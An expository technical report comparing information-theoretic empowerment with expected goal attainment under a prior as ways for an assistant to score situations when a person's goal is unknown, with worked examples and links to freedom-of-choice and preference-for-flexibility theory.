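# Maximising over action distributions or averaging over a prior on goals when a person's goal is unknown

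## The problem and the two scores

An assistant often has to arrange a situation for someone without knowing their goal. A robot that tidies a workshop decides which tools stay within reach, and a program that lays out a control panel decides which buttons the user will have. The assistant can't pick the arrangement that best serves a goal it doesn't know, but it can look for one that leaves the person well equipped to pursue whatever the goal turns out to be. To do this, it needs to give each situation it could create a score, which is higher when the person can do more of what they might want.

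One candidate is empowerment, which measures in bits how much influence a person's actions could have on what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general-purpose utility function for animals and robots, and summed it up as advice to keep one's options open when all else is equal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't imagined when they might need the corkscrew. The other candidate is expected attainment. The assistant assigns a probability to each of several goals the person might have, works out how well the person could do on each, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities.

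Empowerment began as a drive for an agent to increase its own influence, and later work applied it to other people. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that raises a human's empowerment and compares it, in a grid world with movable blocks, with assistants that try to infer the human's goal. One version of goal inference treated every space in the grid as a possible goal, and another considered only two. Some of the inferring assistants failed when a block lay on the goal and the human stood beside it. An assistant that raised the human's empowerment would have moved the block. However, the empowerment assistant sometimes blocked the goal because its estimate of empowerment was inaccurate.

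This report compares two scores that don't require goal inference. For expected attainment, the assistant fixes its probabilities over goals beforehand, so it can score a situation without having watched the person do anything.

### Menus, outcomes and goals

A *menu* is the set of actions open to the human in a situation, each with its probabilities over outcomes. P(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*. A menu with *m* actions and *N* outcomes is a table of these probabilities with *m* rows and *N* columns, in which every row adds up to 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) represents situations by such tables in its simulations. Information theorists call such a table a channel, with the action as its input and the outcome as its output.

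Salge and colleagues treat a sequence of steps as one action if the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, and the same definitions then apply.

A *goal* is how the human wants the world to be. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) represents it as the set of states in which the goal counts as attained. In the simplest case, that set contains a single outcome. Other papers use a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome and so allows for second-best results. Both fit one notation, in which V(a, g) is the value of action *a* to someone with goal *g*, averaged over the action's possible outcomes. When *g* is a single outcome, V(a, g) is P(g | a).

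The *attainment probability* of a goal, c(g) for short, is the probability that the human reaches *g* when pursuing it. For a human who knows the menu and picks the best action on it, this is the largest entry in that goal's column:

c(g) = max over a of P(g | a)

The *input distribution* p(a) gives the probability that the human takes each action. The *prior on goals* p(g) gives the probability, fixed before anyone scores the situation, that the human wants each thing. They are easy to confuse because a distribution over goals produces a distribution over actions when people act on their goals. But while p(g) is a claim about what someone wants, empowerment uses p(a) as a measuring tool, which need not be a claim about anyone.

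### Empowerment

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome S′ takes the value *s* with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S′) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that goes away once one knows which action the human took:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

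The last term is the entropy of the outcome given the action, averaged over the actions under p(a). Mutual information therefore depends on behaviour as well as on the menu. Someone who presses the same button every time produces zero bits on any panel, because the action is already certain and the outcome adds no information about it.

To get a number that belongs to the menu alone, one takes the largest mutual information that any input distribution could produce. Information theorists call this the capacity of the channel, and it is the definition of empowerment:

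empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

In Klyubin and colleagues' examples, an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has zero empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues show that when each action's outcome is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. Noise makes empowerment harder to calculate, and a standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from some distribution over actions and shifts probability towards the more informative ones until the empowerment estimate stops rising.

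The input distribution that achieves the maximum is no forecast of the human's behaviour. Salge and colleagues stress that it differs from the way an empowerment-driven agent acts, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as a device for scoring the state. They also point out that no goal variable appears in the formula. (Capacity has an equivalent form as a worst-case quantity, a minimum of a maximum, which invites the thought that it guards against the worst goal.)

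### Expected attainment

The rival formula starts from the goals:

expected attainment = Σ p(g) · [max over a of V(a, g)]

For each goal, the human picks the action that serves it best, and the score is the average of the results, weighted by the prior. When goals are outcomes to reach, the bracketed term is c(g), and the score is the probability that the human ends up with the outcome they wanted.

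In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a score of this form, with reward functions in place of goals. They define an agent's own power as its ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by average optimal value, which is the best return available from the current state, averaged over randomly drawn reward functions. (Their final definition also subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control.) They acknowledge that the score depends on the distribution. If all the probability is on a reward function that rewards being in a terminal state, that state gets the highest power, even though the agent can never do anything again from there.

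The order of maximising and averaging matters. Suppose each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single available outcome is then worth 1/2 on average, but the better of two is worth 2/3, figures that Turner and colleagues use in a worked example. The gain comes from choosing after the values are known. If the maximum were taken outside the average, the human would have to choose an action before finding out what they wanted, and a second option with the same average value would add nothing.

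Both scores contain a maximum, so calling one "the score that maximises" and the other "the score that averages" can mislead. Empowerment takes its maximum over distributions of actions and involves no goal. Expected attainment takes the maximum over single actions for each goal, then averages the results over goals. A human with a known goal gains nothing from mixing actions, because the best single action is at least as good as any mixture. The quantity that empowerment maximises is zero when the distribution puts all its weight on one action, and can be positive only when the distribution spreads over several.

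### Menus A and B

A small example shows that the two scores can disagree about which situation is better. It has three outcomes, and the assistant can give the human one of two menus.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A, action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu A, action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Menu B, action 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Menu B, action 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Menu B, action 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

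Menu A has two buttons that always work, but neither produces outcome 3. Menu B has a button for every outcome, but each button misfires one time in five.

The capacity of A is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The action determines the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when the human uses both buttons equally often.

On Menu B, knowing the action still leaves some doubt. Every row contains the same three numbers, so the doubt is the same for every action:

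H(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) = 0.8 × 0.322 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.922 bits

I(A; S′) therefore equals H(S′) − 0.922 for every input distribution, so it is largest when the outcomes are as evenly spread as possible. Choosing the three buttons with equal probability makes the outcomes exactly even, which gives a capacity of log₂ 3 − 0.922 ≈ 0.663 bits. An assistant that maximises the human's empowerment gives them Menu A.

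Under a uniform prior, each outcome has probability 1/3 of being the one the human wants. On Menu A the attainment probabilities are 1, 1 and 0, so the expected attainment is about 0.667. On Menu B they are all 0.8, so the expected attainment is 0.8. An assistant that maximises expected attainment therefore gives the human Menu B.

The reversal depends on the prior. Menu B yields 0.8 under every prior, while Menu A yields 1 minus the probability that the human wants outcome 3. Menu B is therefore better whenever the prior gives outcome 3 a probability above 0.2. If that probability is only 0.1, Menu A is better, yielding 0.9 against 0.8.

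The two scores disagree because missing outcomes and misfires affect them differently. Menu A loses capacity only because it lacks a third option, and its capacity would still be 1 bit if the column for outcome 3 were deleted. Its expected attainment, however, falls by the full prior probability of outcome 3. Misfires affect capacity more, since an error rate of one in five lowers expected attainment by 0.2 but removes 0.922 of the 1.585 bits that a perfect three-button panel would have.

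The two scores disagree over a range of reliabilities for Menu B's buttons, including the 0.8 used in the example. Suppose each button reaches its own outcome with probability *q* and splits the remainder evenly between the other two. Under the uniform prior, B has the higher expected attainment when *q* exceeds 2/3, but it has the higher capacity only when *q* exceeds about 0.896. Between those values, the scores rank the two menus in opposite orders.

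A published pair of menus falls in the same band. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) compare two states. In the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. In the second, it can aim at any of three targets, reaching the chosen one with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60. The two-target state has higher empowerment, but the three-target state gives better returns when a reward is drawn from a prior that treats all the targets alike and the agent picks the best behaviour for that reward.

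These cases were built by hand, but simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow an estimate of how often the two scores disagree on menus that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 menus each, every menu with eight actions and five outcomes, and compared rankings within each environment. One of the quantities they ranked rises strictly with the sum of the attainment probabilities, so it puts menus in the same order as expected attainment under a uniform prior. Its rank correlation with capacity (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.581, which implies that the two scores order about 79 per cent of pairs alike and reverse the other 21 per cent. Although the scores are related, an assistant that substituted one for the other would still make a fair number of choices that were wrong according to the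 score it replaced.

### Two questions inside the choice

Empowerment is measured in bits and maximises over distributions, while expected attainment is measured in goals reached and takes a distribution as given. Either unit can be combined with either treatment of the distribution, which gives four scores. The figures below use the uniform prior on goals wherever a score takes a distribution as given, and assume that a human who faces Menu A and wants outcome 3 chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin.

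| | Maximise over the distribution | Take the distribution as given |
|---|---|---|
| **Bits** | Empowerment: max over p(a) of I(A; S′). A: 1, B: 0.663 | Effective empowerment: I(A; S′) at the human's own p(a). A: 1, B: 0.663 |
| **Attainment** | Attainment of the easiest goal: max over p(g) of Σ p(g) c(g). A: 1, B: 0.8 | Expected attainment: Σ p(g) c(g) at the stated p(g). A: 0.667, B: 0.8 |

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that the human's actual way of acting produces. Ji and colleagues use the term for the information that a particular set of behaviours realises. They call the maximised quantity *potential empowerment* and complain that recent work does not always distinguish the two. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the same idea "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it is a lower bound on the capacity.

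The bottom left cell is there for completeness, and it makes a poor guide for an assistant. Expected attainment is a weighted average, so if one may choose the weights, the best choice puts everything on the goal that is easiest to reach. Any menu with one certain action then gets a perfect 1, whatever else it lacks. Mutual information behaves differently under the same treatment because it rewards spread: the maximising distribution for Menu A uses both buttons, and for Menu B all three. Maximising over the weights is a sensible way to measure the breadth of a menu in bits and a useless one in attainment. (Individual power, the score that Heitzig and Potham propose, also counts attainment, but sums over the goals without a stated prior.)

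In this example, menu A scores higher than menu B in three of the four cells. A still scores higher if we replace the maximum with the human's own behaviour but keep counting in bits, or if we measure attainment instead of bits but keep choosing the weights freely. B scores higher only when we make both changes.

A different prior puts Menu B ahead in bits as well. Suppose the human wants outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability and never wants outcome 2. If the human presses button 1 on Menu A when outcome 3 is unavailable, they press it every time, and effective empowerment drops to zero. On Menu B they press buttons 1 and 3 equally often, and effective empowerment is about 0.447 bits. The capacities are still 1 bit for Menu A and 0.663 bits for Menu B.

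Real people do not choose their actions to maximise information. This is a reason to prefer the right-hand column to the left, which takes the maximum over p(a), but it does not settle whether to count bits or attainment. One could object to bits on the grounds that a person cares about getting what they want, not about how easily their actions can be inferred from the outcome. That objection supports the lower row, but one still has to say where the weights on the goals come from.

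## The case for the maximum over action distributions

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv designed empowerment so that nobody would have to supply such weights. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they object that somebody has to design a utility function for each system and task and then adjust it by hand. They looked instead for something that many specific drives have in common. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, points out that sugar keeps a bacterium alive long enough to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money opens up more activities to a person. It also cites the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to count the moves open to them. All of these are useful for many purposes, so it makes sense to pursue them before knowing the purpose.

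The argument for the maximum was originally about an agent's own survival. Animals can't learn from fatal mistakes, and deaths give a species too little feedback for it to evolve a separate rule for every situation. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a general drive towards control could guide behaviour where there is no specific rule. This drive wouldn't need a special penalty for dying, because all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

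For an assistant, the attraction is how little the score requires. Expected attainment needs a list of goals, a probability for each, and a common scale on which to add up the results. Giving every attained goal a value of 1 is already such a scale, and on it a mended roof counts for as much as a cup of tea. Capacity needs only the table of probabilities P(s | a). Nobody has to attach a meaning to the agent's movements or to what it senses, and Klyubin and colleagues write of this feature: ["This, we believe, is its greatest power."]

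Taking the maximum over action distributions makes the score independent of the person's actual behaviour. This is useful to an assistant because it must score situations it hasn't created yet, where there is no behaviour to observe. People also leave many of their options unused. A fire exit that nobody has opened in ten years is still a way out, but a score based on past behaviour would not count it.

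Weighting all actions equally would also ignore behaviour, but redundant buttons would then affect the score. Suppose a panel has three buttons, two that produce outcome 1 and one that produces outcome 2. Pressing them equally often yields 0.918 bits, whereas a panel with one button for each outcome yields 1 bit, so the duplicate button lowers the score. Both panels have a capacity of 1 bit, because the maximising distribution for the three-button panel gives half its weight to the button for outcome 2 and splits the other half between the duplicates. Adding an action can never lower capacity, since the input distribution can give the new action zero probability.

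### The AI Empowerment Hypothesis

Salge and colleagues turned the proposal into a claim about artificial agents. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" is that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation that produces behaviour beneficial for a range of goals. The argument is that an agent's options are a proxy for how prepared it is, and preparedness is a proxy for how well it will do later. An agent can calculate its options from its immediate surroundings, whereas evaluating later success directly would mean working through a great many possible futures.

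Klyubin and colleagues studied a maze of 100 cells in which an agent can step to an adjacent cell or stay put. In five moves it can reach 11 cells from the worst starting points and 46 from the best, which gives empowerment values of 3.46 and 5.52 bits. Looking ten moves ahead, they found that cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells. That average is also the expected distance to a destination that is equally likely to be any other cell. So in this maze, ranking cells by empowerment gives roughly the same result as averaging over destinations, even though empowerment is calculated without specifying any destination.

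It is unclear how far this extends. Salge and colleagues describe later work that found a similar correlation in random networks and in a grid with a pushable box. In the grid, the correlation did not hold when the box was beyond the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers. They add that nobody had characterised the worlds in which the correlation holds.

They also state the most obvious objection to their hypothesis, that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to the state somebody has in mind if that state isn't highly empowered. Their simulated pendulum shows that the favoured state can depend on an incidental detail such as the size of the motor. With a weak motor, maximising empowerment typically swings the pendulum upright and keeps it there, which is what most observers would want. With a stronger motor, the pendulum may stay hanging down, because the motor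 can move it to every relevant state from there. Salge and colleagues don't regard the examples as conclusive. A fairer test would compare empowerment with returns under an explicit prior on rewards, as later work does.

### Counting what someone can reach

The case for capacity is easiest to judge when each action has only one possible outcome. Capacity is then log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of reachable outcomes, because the entropy of the outcomes is highest when the human reaches each one equally often. On an open grid, the human can reach 2*k*² + 2*k* + 1 cells in *k* steps, so five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

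The logarithm rises with *n*, so ranking these menus by capacity gives the same order as ranking them by the number of reachable outcomes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces the idea to a maxim of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

Economists who study freedom of choice arrived at the same count without information theory. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and proposed three axioms:

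- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: if an option is on neither of two menus, adding it to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

Together with transitivity, these axioms allow only one ranking, by number of options. Suppose one traveller can only take the train and another can only take a blue car. By indifference, they are equally free. If each also gets a red car, they are still equally free by independence, so {train, red car} ties with {blue car, red car}. Swapping options one at a time like this shows that all menus of the same size tie. Strict monotonicity ranks two options above one, and independence extends this to larger menus.

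Someone who accepts these axioms has a reason to rank menus whose outcomes are certain by capacity, and an equally good reason to rank them by expected attainment under a uniform prior. If each goal is one of *N* outcomes and the human can reach *n* of them for certain, expected attainment is *n*/*N*, which gives the same order. The axioms therefore support counting reachable outcomes, but they give no reason to prefer maximising over input distributions to averaging across goals. The two scores rank menus differently only when the prior is uneven, when goals are more complicated than single outcomes, or when actions can fail to produce the intended outcome.

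The standard objection to counting is that it treats a traveller who can choose between a train and a car the same as one who can choose between two cars that differ only in their paint, though the second traveller hardly has a choice. The problem comes from independence, because a red car adds much more to a menu that has only a train than to one that already has a blue car. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule "naive".

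One reply is to count groups of similar options instead of single options. In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed a ranking that takes as given which options are similar. It ranks each menu by the smallest number of groups its options can be sorted into, where all the options in a group must be similar to one another. The two cars then count once. *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (Lahiri 2001) showed that three axioms single out this ranking. Lahiri keeps indifference between no-choice situations, but his other two axioms, a monotonicity condition and a composition condition, both refer to the similarity relation.

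Another reply is to measure how far apart the two most different options are. This deals with the car example, but it oddly implies that people who may voice only the far-left and far-right opinions on a question have as much freedom of speech as people who may also voice everything in between.

A measure could also take account of what people prefer. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, discusses both counting options and indirect utility, which values a menu by its best option, and considers ways of combining the two. Including preferences can explain why the paint doesn't matter, but it gives up the advantage of leaving them out.

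Empowerment partly answers the objection because it counts outcomes, so it treats two actions with identical effects as one. But someone still has to decide which outcomes are different. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* illustrates this problem with turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions are the same if the outcome is just the page that is now visible, but different if it includes the feeling in each hand. To settle this, the paper defines outcomes by what the agent perceives. This doesn't work well for humans, who can see the difference between red and blue paint even if they don't care about it, and may care a great deal about things they'll never perceive, such as whether a parcel reaches a stranger.

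The choice of sensor can change empowerment considerably. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over five steps in a grid with a pushable box, using two sensors that left the agent equally able to push the box. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, or about 61 distinguishable results. When it also reported the box's position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable results.

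Recording everything doesn't avoid the choice either. Salge and colleagues point out that if the sensor also recorded every past action, each sequence of actions would count as a separate outcome, and every situation would get the same score. A very long horizon has a similar effect in the maze, because the agent can reach every cell from every other. Empowerment can rank situations only if the description of outcomes leaves something out. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the components of the future that the agent seeks to control. This is a sensible way to choose a sensor, but it requires some judgement about what the agent might want before anyone calculates the capacity. The claim that empowerment needs no goals is therefore true only once somebody has fixed the list of outcomes.

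### Computing the maximum when actions misfire

Counting no longer works when actions have uncertain outcomes, because outcomes can then vary within a single action as well as between actions. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik's *Ranking Sets of Objects* surveys rankings of sets of options that a person can choose from, and of sets of outcomes under complete uncertainty, where the person can't choose which one occurs. A noisy menu combines the two, since the person chooses the action and chance determines its outcome. Capacity measures the differences between the actions' outcome distributions and subtracts the spread within each one.

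Raising 2 to the power of the capacity converts bits into a number of options. Menu A has a capacity of 1 bit, so it offers 2 options. Menu B has three buttons, but its capacity of 0.663 bits corresponds to about 1.58 options. This fraction has an exact meaning only in the long run. If someone pressed Menu B's buttons a large number of times, *k*, and planned the whole sequence to allow for misfires, they could select among roughly 1.58ᵏ results with very little chance of confusion. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that capacity in this sense describes repeated uses. A person who will press one button once can't spread the risk of a misfire over many presses, which weakens the case for judging their menu by this figure.

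Noise can also partly serve as a similarity relation. Salge and colleagues observe that a little noise favours actions whose results lie far apart, because neighbouring results overlap. This discounts near-duplicates that noise makes hard to tell apart, but not two cars that nobody could mistake for each other.

A lamp with a faulty switch shows how the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates the capacity of a noisy menu. The lamp is off. If the human leaves the switch alone (action 1), the lamp always stays off. If they press it (action 2), the lamp comes on half the time.

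1. Start with any input distribution that gives every action some probability. An even split is the usual choice. The algorithm multiplies probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays there.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurs under this distribution. With an even split the lamp ends up off with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and on with probability 0.25.
3. Give each action a number *d* that measures how much its outcomes differ from these overall frequencies: d(a) = Σ P(s | a) log₂ [P(s | a) / p(s)]. For leaving the switch alone, d = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415. For pressing it, d = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.208.
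4. Average the *d* values under the current distribution. This gives the mutual information, here 0.311 bits.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its *d*, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The products are 0.667 and 0.577, which rescale to 0.536 and 0.464.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the mutual information hardly changes.

| | Leave alone | Press | d (leave) | d (press) | Mutual information |
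|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| After two updates | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| In the limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each update moves probability towards the action with the larger *d*. That action's outcomes then become more typical, which lowers its *d* and raises the other. The process settles when the two are equal, because shifting probability in either direction would no longer help. The capacity of the switch is 0.322 bits, or 1.25 options. The even split was already within about 3 per cent of this capacity, so the exact choice of input distribution makes little difference on this menu.

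### What the maximising distribution is for

The algorithm's final distribution has the human pressing the switch 40 per cent of the time, but nobody who cares about the lamp would act this way. Someone who wants light would press the switch every time, and someone who wants darkness would never press it. The 2005 papers interpret the maximising distribution as the one an agent should follow to transmit as much information as possible to its own sensors. An agent with a different aim has no reason to follow it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calls it a "probing policy", which describes its role more accurately.

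*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates the difference with a cliff. Suppose an agent would break in the fall or face a long climb back. Standing near the edge may still have high empowerment, because jumping leads to a result the agent can't get elsewhere, and the maximising distribution will give the jump some probability. But the agent doesn't jump, because it calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and chooses the move with the highest value, and the bottom of the cliff has low empowerment. If its footing is unreliable, it also stays slightly back from the edge, since it might fall.

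An agent that only ever maximises its own empowerment collects options without using them, which is strange. This matters less for an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment, because that person uses the options for whatever they want.

### From the robot's options to the human's

Salge and Polani proposed this use in their paper on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that a robot must not harm a human, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. They argue that a robot can't apply rules written in ordinary language, because even people disagree about what counts as "harm" and a robot perceives the world very differently from a person. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts their "bottom-up" approach with top-down attempts to define correct behaviour.

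They replace the laws with three capacities. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to avoid breaking down or getting stuck. The human's empowerment, which runs from the human's actions to the human's sensors, gives the robot a reason to protect the human and keep out of their way. The third, which they call human-to-robot transfer empowerment, runs from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. It rewards the robot for staying where the human can influence it and for responding consistently, so that people could learn which gestures produce which responses. This is a loose substitute for obedience, because any consistent response would do, even one the human didn't intend.

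One of their simulations shows how the human's empowerment could guide a robot without a stated goal. A laser beam blocks the human's path, but the robot can safely interrupt the beam with its body. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the human can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the human and obstructs them. If the robot is far away, its position makes no difference. The robot has a reason to block the beam only when the human is close enough to cross it. Nobody has told the robot that the human wants to cross, and the human may not want to.

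Because it takes the maximum over action distributions, a robot calculating a human's empowerment doesn't have to predict what the human will do. It still has to know which actions the human can take, what they can perceive, and how the world will respond. A robot calculating its own empowerment does need a prediction, because the human is part of its environment. Salge and Polani describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, and therefore kept out of the player's line of fire. The remedy was to have the companion assume that the player wouldn't kill it. People who later built assistants that calculate a human's empowerment had to decide whether to assume that the human could use every option.

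Salge and Polani don't claim that their proposal gives a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treat it as secondary to whatever job the robot has. They also identify the horizon, the number of steps the robot looks ahead, as a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon could stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would treat a restriction whose benefit comes much later as only a loss. They compare such restrictions to environmental laws, which limit what people may do now to prevent damage in the long run. A longer horizon would in principle let the robot account for the later benefit, but the number of action sequences it has to consider grows exponentially with the horizon.

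## The case for an expectation under a prior on goals

Salge and Polani's robot clears the human's way past a laser beam without estimating how likely the human is to want to cross. Someone who favours averaging over goals would start with that estimate, because they think the assistant should treat uncertainty about a person's goal like uncertainty about anything else.

### Goals as one more unknown

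Suppose an assistant is packing a traveller's bag and has room for either an umbrella or a swimming costume. It doesn't know whether it will rain or whether the traveller will want to swim. It estimates the probability of rain and weighs it against how unpleasant it is to get wet. It's hard to see why the swim should need a different rule. An assistant that uses capacity already has probabilities for what the machine will do, since the table P(s | a) records how often each button misfires, but it has none for what the person will want.

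The general argument goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned probabilities to the possibilities and maximised average utility. One of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, means that when an assistant chooses between menus, a goal that both menus serve equally well shouldn't affect the choice. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, take Savage's theorem as their model, but they also point out that it can be used either as a reason to use probabilities or as a guide to which condition to reject. Keynes and Knight had argued that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and Ellsberg later identified the sure-thing principle as the condition that rules out an aversion to unknown probabilities.

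Heitzig and Potham don't let their robot form any beliefs about a person's actual goals, because goals change and nobody can reliably identify them. An advocate of averaging would answer that these are reasons to spread the prior widely, and that a robot can do this without claiming to know what anyone wants. (Where the numbers should come from is a separate problem.)

### Who knows the goal when the choice comes

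Expected attainment averages the best result for each goal, so it applies when the human will know their goal by the time they choose an action, even if the assistant never learns it. If nobody will know, one action has to do for every goal, and the maximum moves outside the average:

best on average = max over a of [Σ p(g) · V(a, g)]

The two expectations give very different results on the running example:

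| Uniform prior | Human knows the goal when choosing | Nobody knows the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Menu B | 0.8 | 0.333 |

The right-hand column would contain 1/3 for any menu with three outcomes. An action's probabilities add up to 1, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the wanted one, every action has a 1/3 chance of reaching it. Without knowledge of the goal, a panel with one button would therefore do as well as a panel with several. Under this prior, extra options help only because the human knows what they want when choosing, and that knowledge is worth 0.333 on Menu A and 0.467 on Menu B.

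With an uneven prior, which menu is better can depend on whether the human will know their goal. Suppose the probabilities of wanting outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the human will know their goal, Menu B is better, because it reaches the wanted outcome with probability 0.8, against 0.7 on Menu A. If nobody will know, Menu A is better, because the best choice on either menu is button 1, which reaches the wanted outcome with probability 0.4 on Menu A and 0.38 on Menu B.

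Most real cases fall somewhere in between. A student who must pick a degree before knowing what career they want gets little from a longer list of courses, but the same list is valuable if they can choose two years later, when they may know. An assistant that uses expected attainment assumes that the person will know what they want before they have to choose. Economists who study flexibility make the same assumption. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the decision maker expects to learn their taste before choosing from the menu.

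### Preference for flexibility

The formula for expected attainment need not be assumed. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) derived a similar formula from how a person ranks menus. The options on his menus involve no chance, like the meals on the menu of a restaurant that someone chooses today for a dinner several months away.

A person who already knows what they'll want can rank each menu by its best item. If they will want fish, then fish and steak together are worth exactly as much as fish alone. So if somebody strictly prefers the longer menu both to fish alone and to steak alone, they must be unsure of their later taste. This is how Kreps gets from a ranking of menus to hidden uncertainty about goals. For a finite set of options, his conditions are:

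- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any menu that contains only some of its options.
- If adding certain options to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that includes the original one brings no gain either.

A ranking meets these conditions exactly when some list of possible tastes *s*, each with its own utility function U(b, s) over options *b*, reproduces it through the score

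V(menu) = Σ over s of [max over b on the menu of U(b, s)]

The person acts as if they will discover their taste and then choose the best option for it.

The main step of a proof is to construct tastes from menus. A menu becomes "full" when every option that would bring no gain on its own is added to it. The third condition guarantees that adding all these options at once brings no gain either. Each full menu defines a taste that is satisfied by every option outside that menu and by none on it. Each taste has a weight, which a menu loses if it lies entirely within the corresponding full menu.

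The remaining step is to choose weights that put the menus in the right order. The only full menus that contain a given menu are its own full version and others that the person ranks strictly higher. One can therefore set the weights one at a time, from the best full menu down, making each one large enough to push its menu below those already placed.

Suppose someone ranks {fish, steak} above {fish}, and {fish} above {steak}. All three menus are full. The menu {fish} produces a taste that only steak satisfies, and {steak} produces a taste that only fish satisfies. If the first taste has weight 1 and the second has weight 2, the fish menu loses 1, the steak menu loses 2, and the menu with both loses nothing. The taste produced by {fish, steak} can be ignored because no option satisfies it. Nehring (1999) gave a simple proof of Kreps's result using conjugate Möbius inversion. He also extended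 the approach to acts whose resulting menu depends on an uncertain state of the world, which is close to the assistant's situation.

Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options meets all of Kreps's conditions. An assistant that ranks menus by empowerment when each option's outcome is certain therefore behaves as if it were averaging over goals, even if its designer never specified a prior.

A uniform prior over single outcomes would reproduce its choices, but so would others. Dekel and colleagues give two lists of tastes that both rank menus of three options by length:

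| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 1′ | Taste 2′ | Taste 3′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under each taste on the left, one option is best and the other two are equally good, while under each taste on the right, no two options are equally good. The totals for menus of one, two and three options are 4, 5 and 6 on the left and 3, 5 and 6 on the right. Both lists therefore rank the menus in the same order, so no choice between menus could show which list is the person's.

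### Menus whose options are lotteries

Dekel and colleagues remove much of this ambiguity by letting the options be lotteries, so that a menu is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, like the rows of Menus A and B. Lotteries help because they show how strongly each taste favours one option over another. For example, suppose a menu contains option 1 and an even gamble between options 2 and 3. Adding an even gamble between options 1 and 2 leaves the total at 5 under the left-hand tastes, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the right-hand tastes, because taste 2′ prefers the new gamble to anything else on the menu.

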